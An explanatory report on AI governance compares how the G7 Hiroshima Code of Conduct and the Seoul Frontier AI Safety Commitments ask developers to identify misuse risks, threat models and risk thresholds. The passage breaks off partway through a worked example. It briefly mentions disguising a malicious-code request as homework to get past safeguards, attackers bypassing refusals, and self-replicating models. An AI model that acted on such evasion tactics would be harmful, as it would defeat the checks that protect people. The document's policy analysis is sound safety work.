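# How the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct and the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments ask developers to identify risks

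## What are the Hiroshima Code of Conduct and the Seoul Commitments?

The Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems (the Hiroshima Code) and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul Commitments) are voluntary international texts for developers of the most capable AI systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT. The Group of Seven (G7), a forum of seven large industrial democracies in which the European Union also takes part, issued the Code on 30 October 2023. Sixteen technology companies accepted the Commitments on 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. Both texts cover ways these systems could do serious harm, including harm that somebody intends. The Code lists risks that developers should test for, while each company that accepted the Commitments promises to state in advance which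 severe risks it would refuse to accept.

### The Hiroshima Code

The Code began at the G7 summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. RTÉ, the Irish public broadcaster, reported that governments were under pressure to move quickly, that legal battles over copyright were under way, and that OpenAI's chief executive had told US lawmakers that week that regulation was essential. In their communiqué of 20 May, the G7 leaders told their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or sound. *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting* (2023), by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists the topics the leaders suggested: governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use. The list did not include weapons or cyberattacks, which came first in the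 Code's own list of risks five months later.

Ministers took up the work by video conference on 7 September 2023. The seven countries and the EU attended, along with the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose earlier AI principles the Code builds on. The ministers agreed that a code for developers was urgent and had a basic outline ready. The leaders issued the finished text and a set of guiding principles on 30 October, as Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs recorded in *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023). In the *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), the leaders welcome the Code and call on developers to commit to applying it.

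The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* has a preamble and eleven actions, which include testing before release, security, public reporting, labelling AI-generated content and protecting personal data. The G7 addressed it to organisations that develop "the most advanced AI systems", including foundation models (large models, trained on broad data, on which others build products) and generative AI. Companies, universities, public bodies and civil society groups may all endorse it, with no entry test or closing date. The G7 called the Code a living document, open to revision, but the process's official website carries the 2023 wording (*Documents of Achievement*, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications).

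On 1 December 2023, G7 ministers welcomed the organisations that had already declared support for the Code and planned a website listing those that committed to it (G7, 2023). The main public sign of adherence today is a report to the OECD. An organisation that commits to the Code and completes a questionnaire about how it applies the Code is listed with its answers on an OECD web page, but the listing is not a certification, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The questionnaire opened on 7 February 2025, and the first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) still counted 25 on 4 May 2026 in its tracker, *Hiroshima AI Process*.

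When the OECD (2026) launched a second version of the questionnaire on 28 May, more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it. They include Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as the online retailer Zalando, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. The OECD now invites organisations that use advanced AI as well as those that build it, and its *Inside AI risk management* is the first in a series of posts on what organisations have submitted. Most of these organisations have no model that could help anyone build a weapon, so the number of pledges is little guide to how the few frontier developers look for this kind of misuse.

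The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and the Partners' Community are easy to confuse with the adherents. The Friends Group is made up of governments and began with 49 countries and regions in May 2024, according to *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025). *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the Friends Group had 66 members and the Partners' Community had 38 organisations. Members support the "spirit" of the process, according to the same ministry's *Supporters* page, but membership does not count as reporting on the Code.

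### The Seoul Commitments

The Seoul Commitments build on earlier work by the UK government. In October 2023, while preparing for an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the UK asked leading companies to publish their safety policies and issued a supporting paper, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, to show what such policies might contain. The paper describes a practice in which a company sets risk thresholds in advance, ties specific safeguards to each one, and is prepared to pause development or deployment if the safeguards are missing. This practice became the core of what companies promised in Seoul seven months later.

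The Bletchley summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023, two days after the G7 issued its Code. It produced a declaration by 28 countries and the European Union, as Total Telecom noted in *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). At the follow-up summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed the Seoul Declaration, which the Australian government reproduces in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Companies separately made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

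Nine of the first sixteen signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others, with home countries as given in TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*, were Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates) and Zhipu.ai (China). The Commitments therefore included companies from two countries, China and the Emirates, whose governments are not among those behind the Seoul Declaration. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records that more organisations were added on 7 February 2025, the day the OECD opened its questionnaire on the Code.

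Authorship of the Seoul Commitments is less clear than authorship of the Code. In its press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the UK government wrote that it and South Korea had "secured" the commitments, but the commitments themselves are promises by companies. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has a copy titled *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Its eight numbered paragraphs set out how the signatories will assess risks, set thresholds and account for what they do. The promises apply only to "frontier AI", which the text defines as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework, covering its severe risks and its responses to them, before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

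The two texts overlap considerably. The Seoul signatories affirm eight existing practices before making new promises. These practices include red-teaming (testing a system by trying to make it do harm or fail), rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and research on societal risks. All eight have counterparts among the Code's eleven actions, and the UK government named the Code as one of the agreements the Commitments build on. The Commitments mainly add the thresholds and the promise to stop if a company cannot keep risks below them.

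The reactions that the government chose to quote in the same press release were warm. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the Commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed them but thought that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

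### What a duty means when nobody can enforce it

In this report, a "duty" is something that a voluntary text asks of those who accept it. No regulator can fine a company for neglecting it. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, who teach at Kyoto and Hitotsubashi universities, class the Code as "soft law", meaning guidance that may help companies prevent harm but cannot guarantee that they follow it. The G7 presented the Code as a stopgap, for use "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches".

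A public promise still lets outsiders compare a company's conduct with what it said it would do. The penalty for breaking the promise is mostly embarrassment, although the OECD may also remove an organisation from its list for acting inconsistently with its own report. In May 2024 it was already unclear how much embarrassment would deter companies. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) noted that four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test models before release. According to a Politico report of late April 2024, three of the four had not yet provided that access.

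Neither text is backed by enforcement, so the strength of each request depends heavily on its verb. The Code mostly uses "should", as in the provision that testing should take place at several points in a system's life, in particular before deployment. The G7 uses the weaker "are encouraged to" for bounty schemes and for records of reported incidents. The only "must" in the Code applies to states, which must abide by their obligations under human rights law.

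In the sentence of the Hiroshima Code that matters most for misuse, organisations "commit to devote attention to the following risks as appropriate" when designing their tests. "Commit to" is the strongest verb the G7 applies to developers, but devoting attention is a weak requirement. A developer could meet it for biological weapons by running months of expert trials or by discussing the matter at one meeting. Although the G7 wrote "organizations commit", a company that never endorsed the Code has made no commitment.

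The phrase "as appropriate" is defensible because the Code covers very different organisations. A laboratory that makes a music generator has no good reason to test it for advice on nerve agents. The G7 asks for measures proportionate to the risks, and a fixed programme of tests for everyone would waste effort. But the wording leaves the developer to decide what is appropriate, and the G7 does not ask developers to publish a reason for passing over a risk on the list. It does ask them to seek traceability for decisions made during development, which might leave an internal record.

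The Seoul signatories used firmer language. They say they "will" assess a frontier model's risks before deploying it, though they will assess risks before and during training, and use outside evaluators, only "as appropriate". In the extreme case, they "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". However, each company sets its own risk thresholds and can change its approach, including what it has promised, without breaching the commitments if it publicly explains the changes.

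### Misuse, threat models and uplift

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Both texts contain the word, but neither defines it. The G7 asks developers to deal with risks "whether accidental or intentional", and the Seoul text in AGORA's copy refers to "foreseeable use and misuse". Misuse and accidents require different kinds of testing. If a hospital's diagnostic program misreads a scan, that is an accident, and ordinary testing on enough scans has a fair chance of exposing the fault. An extortionist who has a chatbot write a convincing email to steal a nurse's password is misusing it. To find such misuse in advance, a tester has to imagine an opponent who wants to cause harm and will try another way if the first fails.

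A threat model is an explicit account of who might use a system to cause harm, how the system would help them, what steps they would take, and what would result. Computer security specialists have long used the term. Without a threat model, a test score is hard to interpret. A model may answer difficult questions about viruses very well, but the danger depends on who would use the answers and what else they would need.

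Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with the AI system than without it. A model that repeats a public manual gives little uplift to somebody who can find the manual, but one that spots and corrects a beginner's mistakes may give a great deal. Uplift also varies with the attacker, since an expert may gain nothing from help that would greatly improve a novice's chances. Neither text uses the word, but the G7 comes close to the idea when it tells developers to consider how AI can "lower barriers to entry" to weapons, "including for non-state actors".

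### A yardstick for threat modelling

It is hard to compare a list of risks, a company's safety framework and a set of questionnaire answers without asking the same questions about each. The five questions below were written for this reference, and neither the G7 nor the Seoul signatories adopted them.

1. Who is the attacker, and with what skills, resources and aims?
2. What help does the model give that attacker, beyond what they could get elsewhere?
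3. What steps lead from that help to the harm, and which of them remain difficult?
4. How large is the harm, and how likely?
5. Which test result would change a decision, for example to delay a release or add a safeguard?

Suppose a criminal group with modest programming skills uses a model to attack hospital computers. A complete threat model would describe the group, the attack code the group needs the model to write, the later steps of entering the network and locking patient records, and the likely scale and frequency of cancelled operations and deaths. It would also name a test result that would lead the developer to hold back the release, such as the model completing the whole intrusion unaided on a simulated hospital network.

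The last question is separate because a developer can describe a danger vividly without committing to anything. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed the frameworks of twelve frontier developers, found commitments so vague that outsiders struggle to predict what a company would decide or to tell whether it has kept them. The fourth question calls for some leniency because nobody has good statistics on attacks that have never happened. A developer that explains why it doesn't know gives a better answer than one that offers a precise figure without evidence.

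The yardstick as a whole is stricter than either text, and it can measure only what a developer discloses. The Seoul signatories may withhold details whose publication would increase risk, which could plausibly include a full description of an attack on a hospital.

| | Hiroshima Code | Seoul Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 30 October 2023 | 21 May 2024 |
| Authors | The G7, working with the OECD and GPAI | Companies' promises, which the UK and South Korean governments secured and announced |
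| Addressees | Any organisation developing the most advanced AI systems | The signatories: 16 companies at first, more by February 2025 |
| What developers are to identify | Risks across the system's life, with attention "as appropriate" to a list that includes weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation | Risks of frontier models, including foreseeable misuse, and above all severe risks |
| Thresholds | None | Yes; each company sets its own |
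| What developers are to publish | Transparency reports on significant new releases; risk management policies | A safety framework; information on how they carry out the commitments, with exceptions for risk and commercial secrets |

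## Which risks does the Hiroshima Code ask developers to look for?

The Code has eleven actions, and Action 1 contains most of its advice on finding risks. It asks developers to take "appropriate measures" to identify, evaluate and mitigate risks, from development through a system's time on the market. A shorter companion text published the same day, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, opens with nearly the same request. Unlike the Code, it doesn't list risks or advise developers on when or where to test.

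### How Action 1 works

The G7 does not define "identify", "evaluate" or "mitigate", so this example uses their ordinary meanings. If a developer has a new general-purpose model that is good at chemistry, identifying a risk means noticing that somebody might ask the model for help with a nerve agent. Evaluating the risk means finding out how much the model's answers would help that person. Mitigating it means making the help less useful or harder to get, for instance by training the model to refuse.

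The G7 asks developers to evaluate models with a combination of methods, though it names only red-teaming, and to use testers from both inside and outside the organisation. Staff know the model best, but they work for a firm that wants to release it. Outsiders are freer to report bad news and may know things that the firm doesn't, such as toxicology. This wording is firmer than that of the Seoul Commitments, whose signatories promise to use outside evaluators only "as appropriate". But the G7 does not explain what makes a tester independent. A contractor who is paid by the developer, sees the model for two days and is barred from publishing could arguably qualify.

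Under the Code, developers should test systems in secure environments and at several checkpoints, especially before release. Security matters in the chemistry example because a successful test may produce a usable recipe. Repeated testing makes sense because a developer may train a model further or connect it to laboratory software, and earlier results are then weak evidence of what the system can do. The G7 sets no minimum number of checkpoints and does not list the changes that should trigger new tests.

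Under Action 1, developers also "should seek to enable traceability" for datasets, processes and decisions, and should document their tests and safeguards. The G7 built the Code on the OECD's AI principles, and the OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* describes traceability as keeping records about data, such as their sources and how developers cleaned them, but not necessarily the data themselves. The OECD adds that records of risk management decisions can support transparency and accountability. In the chemistry example, a full record would show who judged the nerve-agent results good enough for release, and on what evidence. Action 1 does not require the developer to show that record to anyone outside.

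### The seven risks

Developers "commit to devote attention" to seven risks, "as appropriate", when they design their tests.

1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. The G7's example is a system that makes it easier to develop, design, acquire or use a weapon, including for non-state actors, meaning people or groups who do not act for a government.
2. Offensive cyber capabilities. The G7 names the discovery of vulnerabilities, their exploitation and their operational use. It adds that the same capabilities can help defenders and may belong in a system.
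3. Risks to health and safety. These include the effects of systems that interact and use tools, for example by controlling physical equipment or interfering with critical infrastructure.
4. Self-replication. The concern is models that copy themselves or train other models.
5. Risks to society, individuals and communities. The examples are harmful bias, discrimination and breaches of the law, including the law on privacy and data protection.
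6. Threats to democratic values and human rights. The examples are help with disinformation and, again, harm to privacy.
7. Chain reactions. A single event might have considerable effects on a whole city, field of activity or community.

Only part of this list concerns misuse. The CBRN and cyber risks mostly depend on somebody wanting a weapon or access to a network, and disinformation requires somebody who wants to deceive. However, a biased hiring tool can harm applicants without anyone intending it, and interference with a power grid could result from sabotage or a malfunction. The chain-reaction entry covers any cause, and it is the only entry where the G7 indicates how large the harm could be. The G7 does not name fraud or sexual images of children, both crimes that people commit with generative AI, although a developer could include them under risks to society.

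Much of the list seems to come from the voluntary commitments that Amazon, Google, OpenAI and other companies made to the US government in July 2023. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains five of the seven entries in very similar words, along with a promise to work with allies on an international code. The G7 added nuclear weapons, non-state actors, critical infrastructure, models that train other models, threats to democracy and chain reactions.

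The G7 also asked for less effort on each risk. Under the American commitments, companies agreed to give "significant attention" to the listed risks for every major release within scope, and to draw on independent experts in the relevant fields. The Code drops "significant" and adds "as appropriate", and Action 1 does not mention subject experts. This may be because the Code has a wider audience. Universities and public bodies can endorse it, whereas the White House text covered only generative models more powerful than any then on the market.

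European legislators later used the list in the preamble to the EU's AI Act. The passage, reproduced in the European Commission's *Recital 110*, attributes the risks to "international approaches". It follows the Code closely enough to repeat the G7's mistake of dropping the comma from the White House's phrase "design, acquisition". The legislators put intentional misuse first, but left out non-state actors and the defensive value of cyber capabilities.

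### The CBRN and cyber entries against the yardstick

The five questions above show how much of a threat model the G7 supplies for the two entries most clearly about misuse.

| Question | CBRN entry | Cyber entry |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the attacker? | Includes "non-state actors"; nothing on skills, resources or aims | No attacker named |
| What help does the model give, beyond what is available elsewhere? | Lower "barriers to entry"; no point of comparison | Systems may "enable" parts of an attack; no point of comparison |
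| What steps lead to the harm? | Development, design, acquisition and use; no view on which remain difficult | Discovery, exploitation and operational use; no view on which remain difficult |
| How large is the harm, and how likely? | Left to the developer | Left to the developer |
| Which test result would change a decision? | Left to the developer | Left to the developer, with a reminder that the capability may be worth having |

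"Barriers to entry" is the most useful phrase in either item because it directs attention to people who could not build a weapon today. To test whether a model lowers those barriers, a developer has to decide how skilled an attacker to assume, since the model's help depends on the attacker's skill. The developer also has to decide what to compare the model with, such as a search engine, a textbook or last year's models. If every developer compares its new model only with those already on the market, each release can look harmless while the total help available to an attacker keeps growing.

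The entry also groups four kinds of weapon together, although the difficult steps in making them differ. A nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which a chatbot cannot supply. For some biological agents, materials may be less of an obstacle than laboratory skill, so a chatbot's advice on a failed experiment could matter more. A developer could reasonably test more heavily for biological weapons risks than for nuclear ones, but it would have to decide that for itself.

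The eleventh principle in the G7's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* called for safeguards on training data "which could result in harmful model capabilities". These safeguards would have applied before a model existed, and a developer might have applied them to papers on how to make a virus spread more easily. The final principles omit this phrase, as does the Code, where Action 11 deals with data quality, bias, privacy and intellectual property.

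The steps in the cyber entry roughly follow the order of an attack. If a criminal group wanted to extort money from a hospital, discovery would be finding a flaw in the hospital's remote-login software. Exploitation would be writing code that uses the flaw to get in, and operational use would be running that code against the live network. A developer could build a test for each step, but it would need an attacker in mind to know which test matters most, because a skilled group may need help only with discovery while a novice may need help with every step.

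The reminder about defence is sound, since the hospital's own security staff must find the same flaw to repair it, but it makes test results harder to act on. A model that writes a good recipe for a nerve agent is dangerous by almost any standard, whereas a developer whose model is very good at finding software flaws might withhold it, sell it to hospitals, or give security teams access a few months before others. The right choice depends on who will have access and how quickly defenders can make repairs, and the G7 gives no guidance on either point.

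### How Actions 2 to 5 extend the search

Tests before release can cover only the attacks that testers think of. Under Action 2, developers should also monitor their systems after release for vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse, and take appropriate action. The heading refers to "patterns of misuse", which can reveal more than single requests. One question about a poison may come from a novelist, but the same series of questions from forty accounts is harder to explain innocently. Developers could use such evidence to learn who their attackers are, which they have to guess under Action 1.

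Monitoring has limits that the G7 does not discuss. A company that runs a model on its own servers can look for suspicious use, but one that publishes the model for anyone to download generally cannot. A developer can improve its defences by learning from many attempted frauds, but it would be reckless to learn about biological weapons in the same way. For the rarest and worst kinds of misuse, developers have to do most of this work before release.

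Action 3 asks developers to publish a transparency report for every significant new release. The G7 suggests that reports include details of evaluations for safety, security, societal and human rights risks, and the results of red-teaming to judge whether a system is fit to leave development. Good reports could let outsiders make that judgement themselves. But a developer could publish a figure such as "the model refused 98 per cent of harmful requests" without explaining what kind of attacker the test assumed or what the other 2 per cent of answers contained. The White House text had asked companies to include evaluations of dangerous capabilities in their public reports, as far as they could disclose them responsibly, but Action 3 does not include that wording.

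Dangerous capabilities appear instead in Action 4, which covers sharing information with other developers, governments, civil society and academia. This information includes evaluation reports, dangerous capabilities "intended or unintended", and attempts to get round safeguards. For example, if one developer notices someone disguising a request for malicious code as a homework exercise, it can warn other developers so they can test their own models before the same person tries them. The G7 asks for sharing only "as appropriate", requires protection for intellectual property, and sets no deadline for a warning.

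Under Action 5, developers should adopt and disclose risk management policies, keep them up to date and train staff to follow them. The policies should include ways to identify, assess, prevent and address risks, "where feasible" throughout a system's life. Action 5 is the Code's closest counterpart to the safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul. It could make good testing routine rather than a one-time effort, but the G7 does not ask that a policy name who can stop a release or what finding would require them to stop it.

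### "Unreasonable risks" and the "not acceptable" clause

Two phrases in the Code come close to setting a limit on risk. The first is in Action 1, where testing and mitigation should seek to ensure that systems "do not pose unreasonable risks". This implies that some risks are reasonable, but the G7 does not say where the line falls.

OECD Principle 1.4 also uses the word "unreasonable" and expressly covers foreseeable misuse. Its commentary notes that consumer protection and other existing laws already identify unreasonable safety risks, and leaves governments to determine how far those laws apply to AI. Consumer law is hard to apply to weapons risks. A court deciding whether a kettle is unreasonably dangerous can look at past injuries and the cost of a safer design, but there is no comparable record for epidemics started with a chatbot's help, and most of the victims would never have used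 the product.

The second phrase, in the preamble, lists conduct that organisations should avoid when they develop or deploy advanced AI: undermining democratic values, doing particular harm to people or communities, helping terrorists, promoting criminal misuse, and creating substantial risks to safety, security or human rights. The G7 calls such conduct "not acceptable". AGORA's editors describe the clause as a prohibition in their summary of the G7 text. That is a fair reading of its tone, although the clause uses "should" and the text is voluntary.

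The G7 changed this clause twice, both times in ways that affect how it covers misuse. The G7 draft applied to systems "that violate human rights" or do the other listed harms, so a model could be unacceptable in itself. The final versions apply to ways of developing and deploying systems, so a company could argue that it released a dangerous model in an acceptable way. The draft and the final G7 principles also refer to conduct or systems that "enable criminal misuse", while the Code uses "promote". Read literally, "enable" would rule out nearly every general-purpose model, since criminals can use them, while "promote" would rule out very little, since hardly any developer encourages crime. The G7 gives no reason for the change in any of the three texts.

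The Code sets no measurable risk thresholds. Such a threshold needs a quantity to measure, a value, and an action to take when that value is reached. For example, a developer might decide not to release a model if most volunteers without laboratory training can use it to complete a named step towards a weapon. The Code describes risks as "unreasonable", "substantial", "significant" and "systemic" without defining these terms, and it never uses the word "threshold". The idea was already under discussion, since the British government's paper on safety policies described risk thresholds that same month.

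### For and against a broad list

The list's breadth suits the range of organisations the Code addresses. A firm that builds a hiring tool is more likely to cause discrimination than to help someone make a nerve agent, and a list limited to weapons would have left out harms that AI systems can already cause people. A broad list also works as a reminder, since a team of security engineers may not think of disinformation unprompted.

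General wording also suits different legal systems. Habuka and Socol de la Osa found substantial overlap between the Code and the rules of G7 members, and they argue that it can serve as common guidance even without legal force. Companies may follow it because they expect regulation, refer to it in contracts, or find that it affects liability disputes. Yasushi Masaki, the OECD's deputy secretary-general, gives another reason to involve many kinds of organisation. He expects that sharing practices among a broad range of them will help AI spread across industries and firms of all sizes (OECD, 2026). That may well be true, but spreading AI is a different aim from finding misuse.

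The objection is that a developer can attend to every item without modelling a single attack. It could test its model on chemistry questions, run a standard hacking exercise, measure bias, check for self-copying and hold a meeting about risks to elections. It could then truthfully report that it had devoted attention to all seven risks. But it might still not know whether a particular group could use the model to shut down a hospital, because nobody had asked what that group would need.

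Habuka and Socol de la Osa, who broadly support the Code, think its "lack of specificity" limits its practical use. One of their remedies is a fuller list of typical risks, including false outputs, deepfakes, copyright infringement and job losses. This would help organisations that had overlooked one of these risks, but it would do little for threat modelling, since a developer could tick off the new items as easily as the existing ones. Another proposal, to sort systems by their potential for harm, is more promising because it would at least separate the few models that might help with a weapon from the rest.

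Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*, a French press report on the relaunch of the OECD questionnaire in 2026, found that the Hiroshima process's vocabulary still meant different things to different participants. The G7 could reduce this problem while keeping all seven entries on the list. It could let each developer decide which entries apply and ask for one written attack scenario for each form of misuse the developer considers relevant. This would require a frontier laboratory to identify a possible attacker without asking much of a firm with a music generator.

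## What do the Seoul Commitments ask, and when is a risk intolerable?

In AGORA's copy of the Seoul Commitments, Commitments I to V cover risk management, including the thresholds and the promise to stop that the Hiroshima Code lacks. Commitment VI covers responsibility inside the company, VII and VIII cover openness to outsiders, and three footnotes explain terms.

### Commitments I to IV: from assessment to refusal

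Under Commitment I, a company assesses the risks of its frontier models throughout their lifecycle. The assessment should consider what the model can do, where and how the company develops and deploys it, and how well its safeguards hold up against foreseeable use and misuse. If a developer finds that its model can write code for breaking into a hospital network, it also has to consider who will have access to the model and how easily a criminal could get round its refusals. The word "foreseeable" is loose enough that a company could make little effort to anticipate misuse and still claim to comply. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

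Under Commitment II, the centre of the text, each company will set out thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless it adequately mitigates them. A severe risk therefore becomes intolerable only when it reaches a threshold the company set beforehand and the safeguards are too weak to bring it back below. The signatories define neither "severe" nor "intolerable". They promise to check whether a model has crossed a threshold and to monitor how close it is, which gives them time to prepare safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out further testing showing that a model had crossed a threshold.

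The signatories agreed to set these thresholds with advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate, and in line with international agreements that those governments have joined. They also agreed to explain how they decided on the thresholds and to give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk. The explanation and examples are the closest thing in the text to a request for a threat model, but each company decides how much detail to give. A company could give an example as brief as "our model helps someone build a weapon", or it could write two pages on the type of attacker, the step that the model makes easier and the number of people at risk.

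Under Commitment III, a company describes how it will choose and apply safeguards that keep risks within its thresholds. The commitment's examples include changing a system's behaviour, such as by training a model to refuse certain requests, and securing unreleased weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring.

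Under Commitment IV, if a model reaches a threshold, the company continues to develop or deploy it only if it judges that the residual risk, meaning the risk left after safeguards, would stay below that threshold. If no safeguards can achieve that, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model at all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls such arrangements "if-then commitments".

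This wording suits some thresholds better than others. Suppose a company's threshold is "the model can plan an attack on a hospital network". Training the model to refuse may well reduce the risk, but anyone who gets round the refusal can still use the ability, so the model stays above the threshold. The company needs a separate test of whether its safeguards are good enough.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, go further in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that some thresholds should ignore safeguards altogether because users could then bypass or remove virtually all of them. That is prudent for a model that anyone can download, but for one that a company runs on its own servers, it would remove much of the reason to build better safeguards. The signatories also plainly meant safeguards to count.

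### Commitments V to VIII: investing, accounting and publishing

In Commitment V, companies promise to keep investing in their ability to carry out the first four commitments, and to contribute to and take account of emerging best practice, standards and science. In effect, they were admitting that in May 2024 nobody knew how to do this work well. In Commitment VI, on internal governance, they promise to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources. As under Action 5 of the Hiroshima Code, a company need not name the person who can stop a release.

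Under Commitment VII, companies promise to publish information on how they carry out the first six commitments. A company may withhold information if releasing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. It should still share the details with trusted actors such as its home government, defined in a footnote as the government of the country where it is headquartered. If a Californian company's model helped someone attack a hospital in Kenya, the Kenyan government would not be the company's home government, and the company could decide whether to treat it as a trusted actor.

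Under Commitment VIII, companies agree to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess risks, judge whether the safety framework is adequate, and check that the company follows it. Because of the words "if at all", a company could satisfy this commitment by stating that no outsiders are involved.

### Each company chooses its own threats

None of the eight Seoul commitments mentions weapons, cyberattacks or disinformation, so a signatory has no list to work through like the seven risks in the Hiroshima Code. It has to decide for itself which severe harms its models could cause, which is the first step in building a threat model. But it can also keep its commitments while leaving out a harm that would be awkward or expensive to test for.

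Raman and colleagues found that the early frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all covered CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and models that act autonomously. They consider this selection too narrow, and their own definition of intolerable risk also includes severe harm to human rights, inequality, economic loss and "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". They are right that a model could do grave damage without any single dramatic attack. But a footnote to the Commitments requires that somebody be able to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, and it is hard to see what test would show that a change in values had become intolerable.

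The set of models the Commitments cover also changes over time. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that an earlier British definition of frontier AI referred to "today's most advanced models", and that the Seoul text dropped "today's". The capability needed to count as frontier AI therefore rises as the best models improve. A model can fall outside the Commitments because competitors have overtaken it, even though it is as useful to a criminal as before.

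### Four ways to define a threshold

The same footnote lets companies define thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the context of deployment or other relevant factors. The invented examples below all concern criminals who lock hospitals' computers to extort money.

| Basis of the threshold | Invented example | What the threat model has to supply |
|---|---|---|
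| Capability | The model completes a whole intrusion on a simulated hospital network | Which attackers lack this ability now, and what they would do with it |
| Estimated risk | The model adds more than $10 million a year to expected losses | The number of attempts, their chance of success and the damage |
| Safeguards | Skilled testers get past the model's refusals in under 40 hours | How skilled and patient the attackers are, and what they gain by getting through |
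| Deployment context | Unvetted customers can connect the model to live networks | Who would gain access, and which steps that access makes easier |

A capability threshold requires the least of a company, which only has to decide that some ability looks dangerous. In a paper published a month after the Seoul summit, Koessler and colleagues observed that companies were mostly asking whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and seldom how likely that was. Neglecting likelihood can make a threshold too strict if attackers have no access to the model or society has good defences, and too lax if a modest ability would help many people do harm.

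A risk threshold here is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries have used such limits for decades. Under American aviation rules, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing may occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

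Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in doing the same for AI. The limit applies directly to the harm rather than to a proxy for it. A company can measure the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units, so it can spend its safety budget where it does the most good. Setting the limit beforehand also stops a company from seeing a risk estimate first and then deciding that it is acceptable.

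Risk thresholds depend on estimates of risk, which are hard to make reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, rare catastrophes are hard to predict in any field, and a company that wants to release a model has a motive to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the work among assessors so that none could easily steer the total. For a biological weapon, one assessor would estimate how much a model helps with the idea, another how much it helps with acquiring the agent, and others how much it helps with later stages up to the agent's release. They recommend that, for now, companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to release. They would use computing power, which the EU's AI Act uses as an early filter, only to identify models that deserve a closer look.

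Raman and colleagues reach a similar position. They want "good, not perfect" thresholds that combine several kinds of evidence and leave a margin of safety. For CBRN weapons, they propose a threshold where a model is substantially more useful to somebody planning an attack than the internet, scientific literature and technical manuals. The difference must be more than detectable, so that a developer isn't penalized for running a test sensitive enough to find a tiny effect. For models that anyone can download, they suggest a threshold as low as halfway to the ability of a human expert.

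Later writers have been more critical of capability thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues argue that safeguards are harder to justify when they aren't tied to a concrete harm scenario. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, for example, gave one developer partial credit for defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but found no explicit link between that definition and the developer's capability thresholds. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes combining capabilities, safeguards and context in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it.

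### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Criminal groups try to extort money from hospitals 200 times a year. Two per cent of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $10 million. A new model would raise the success rate to 3 per cent.

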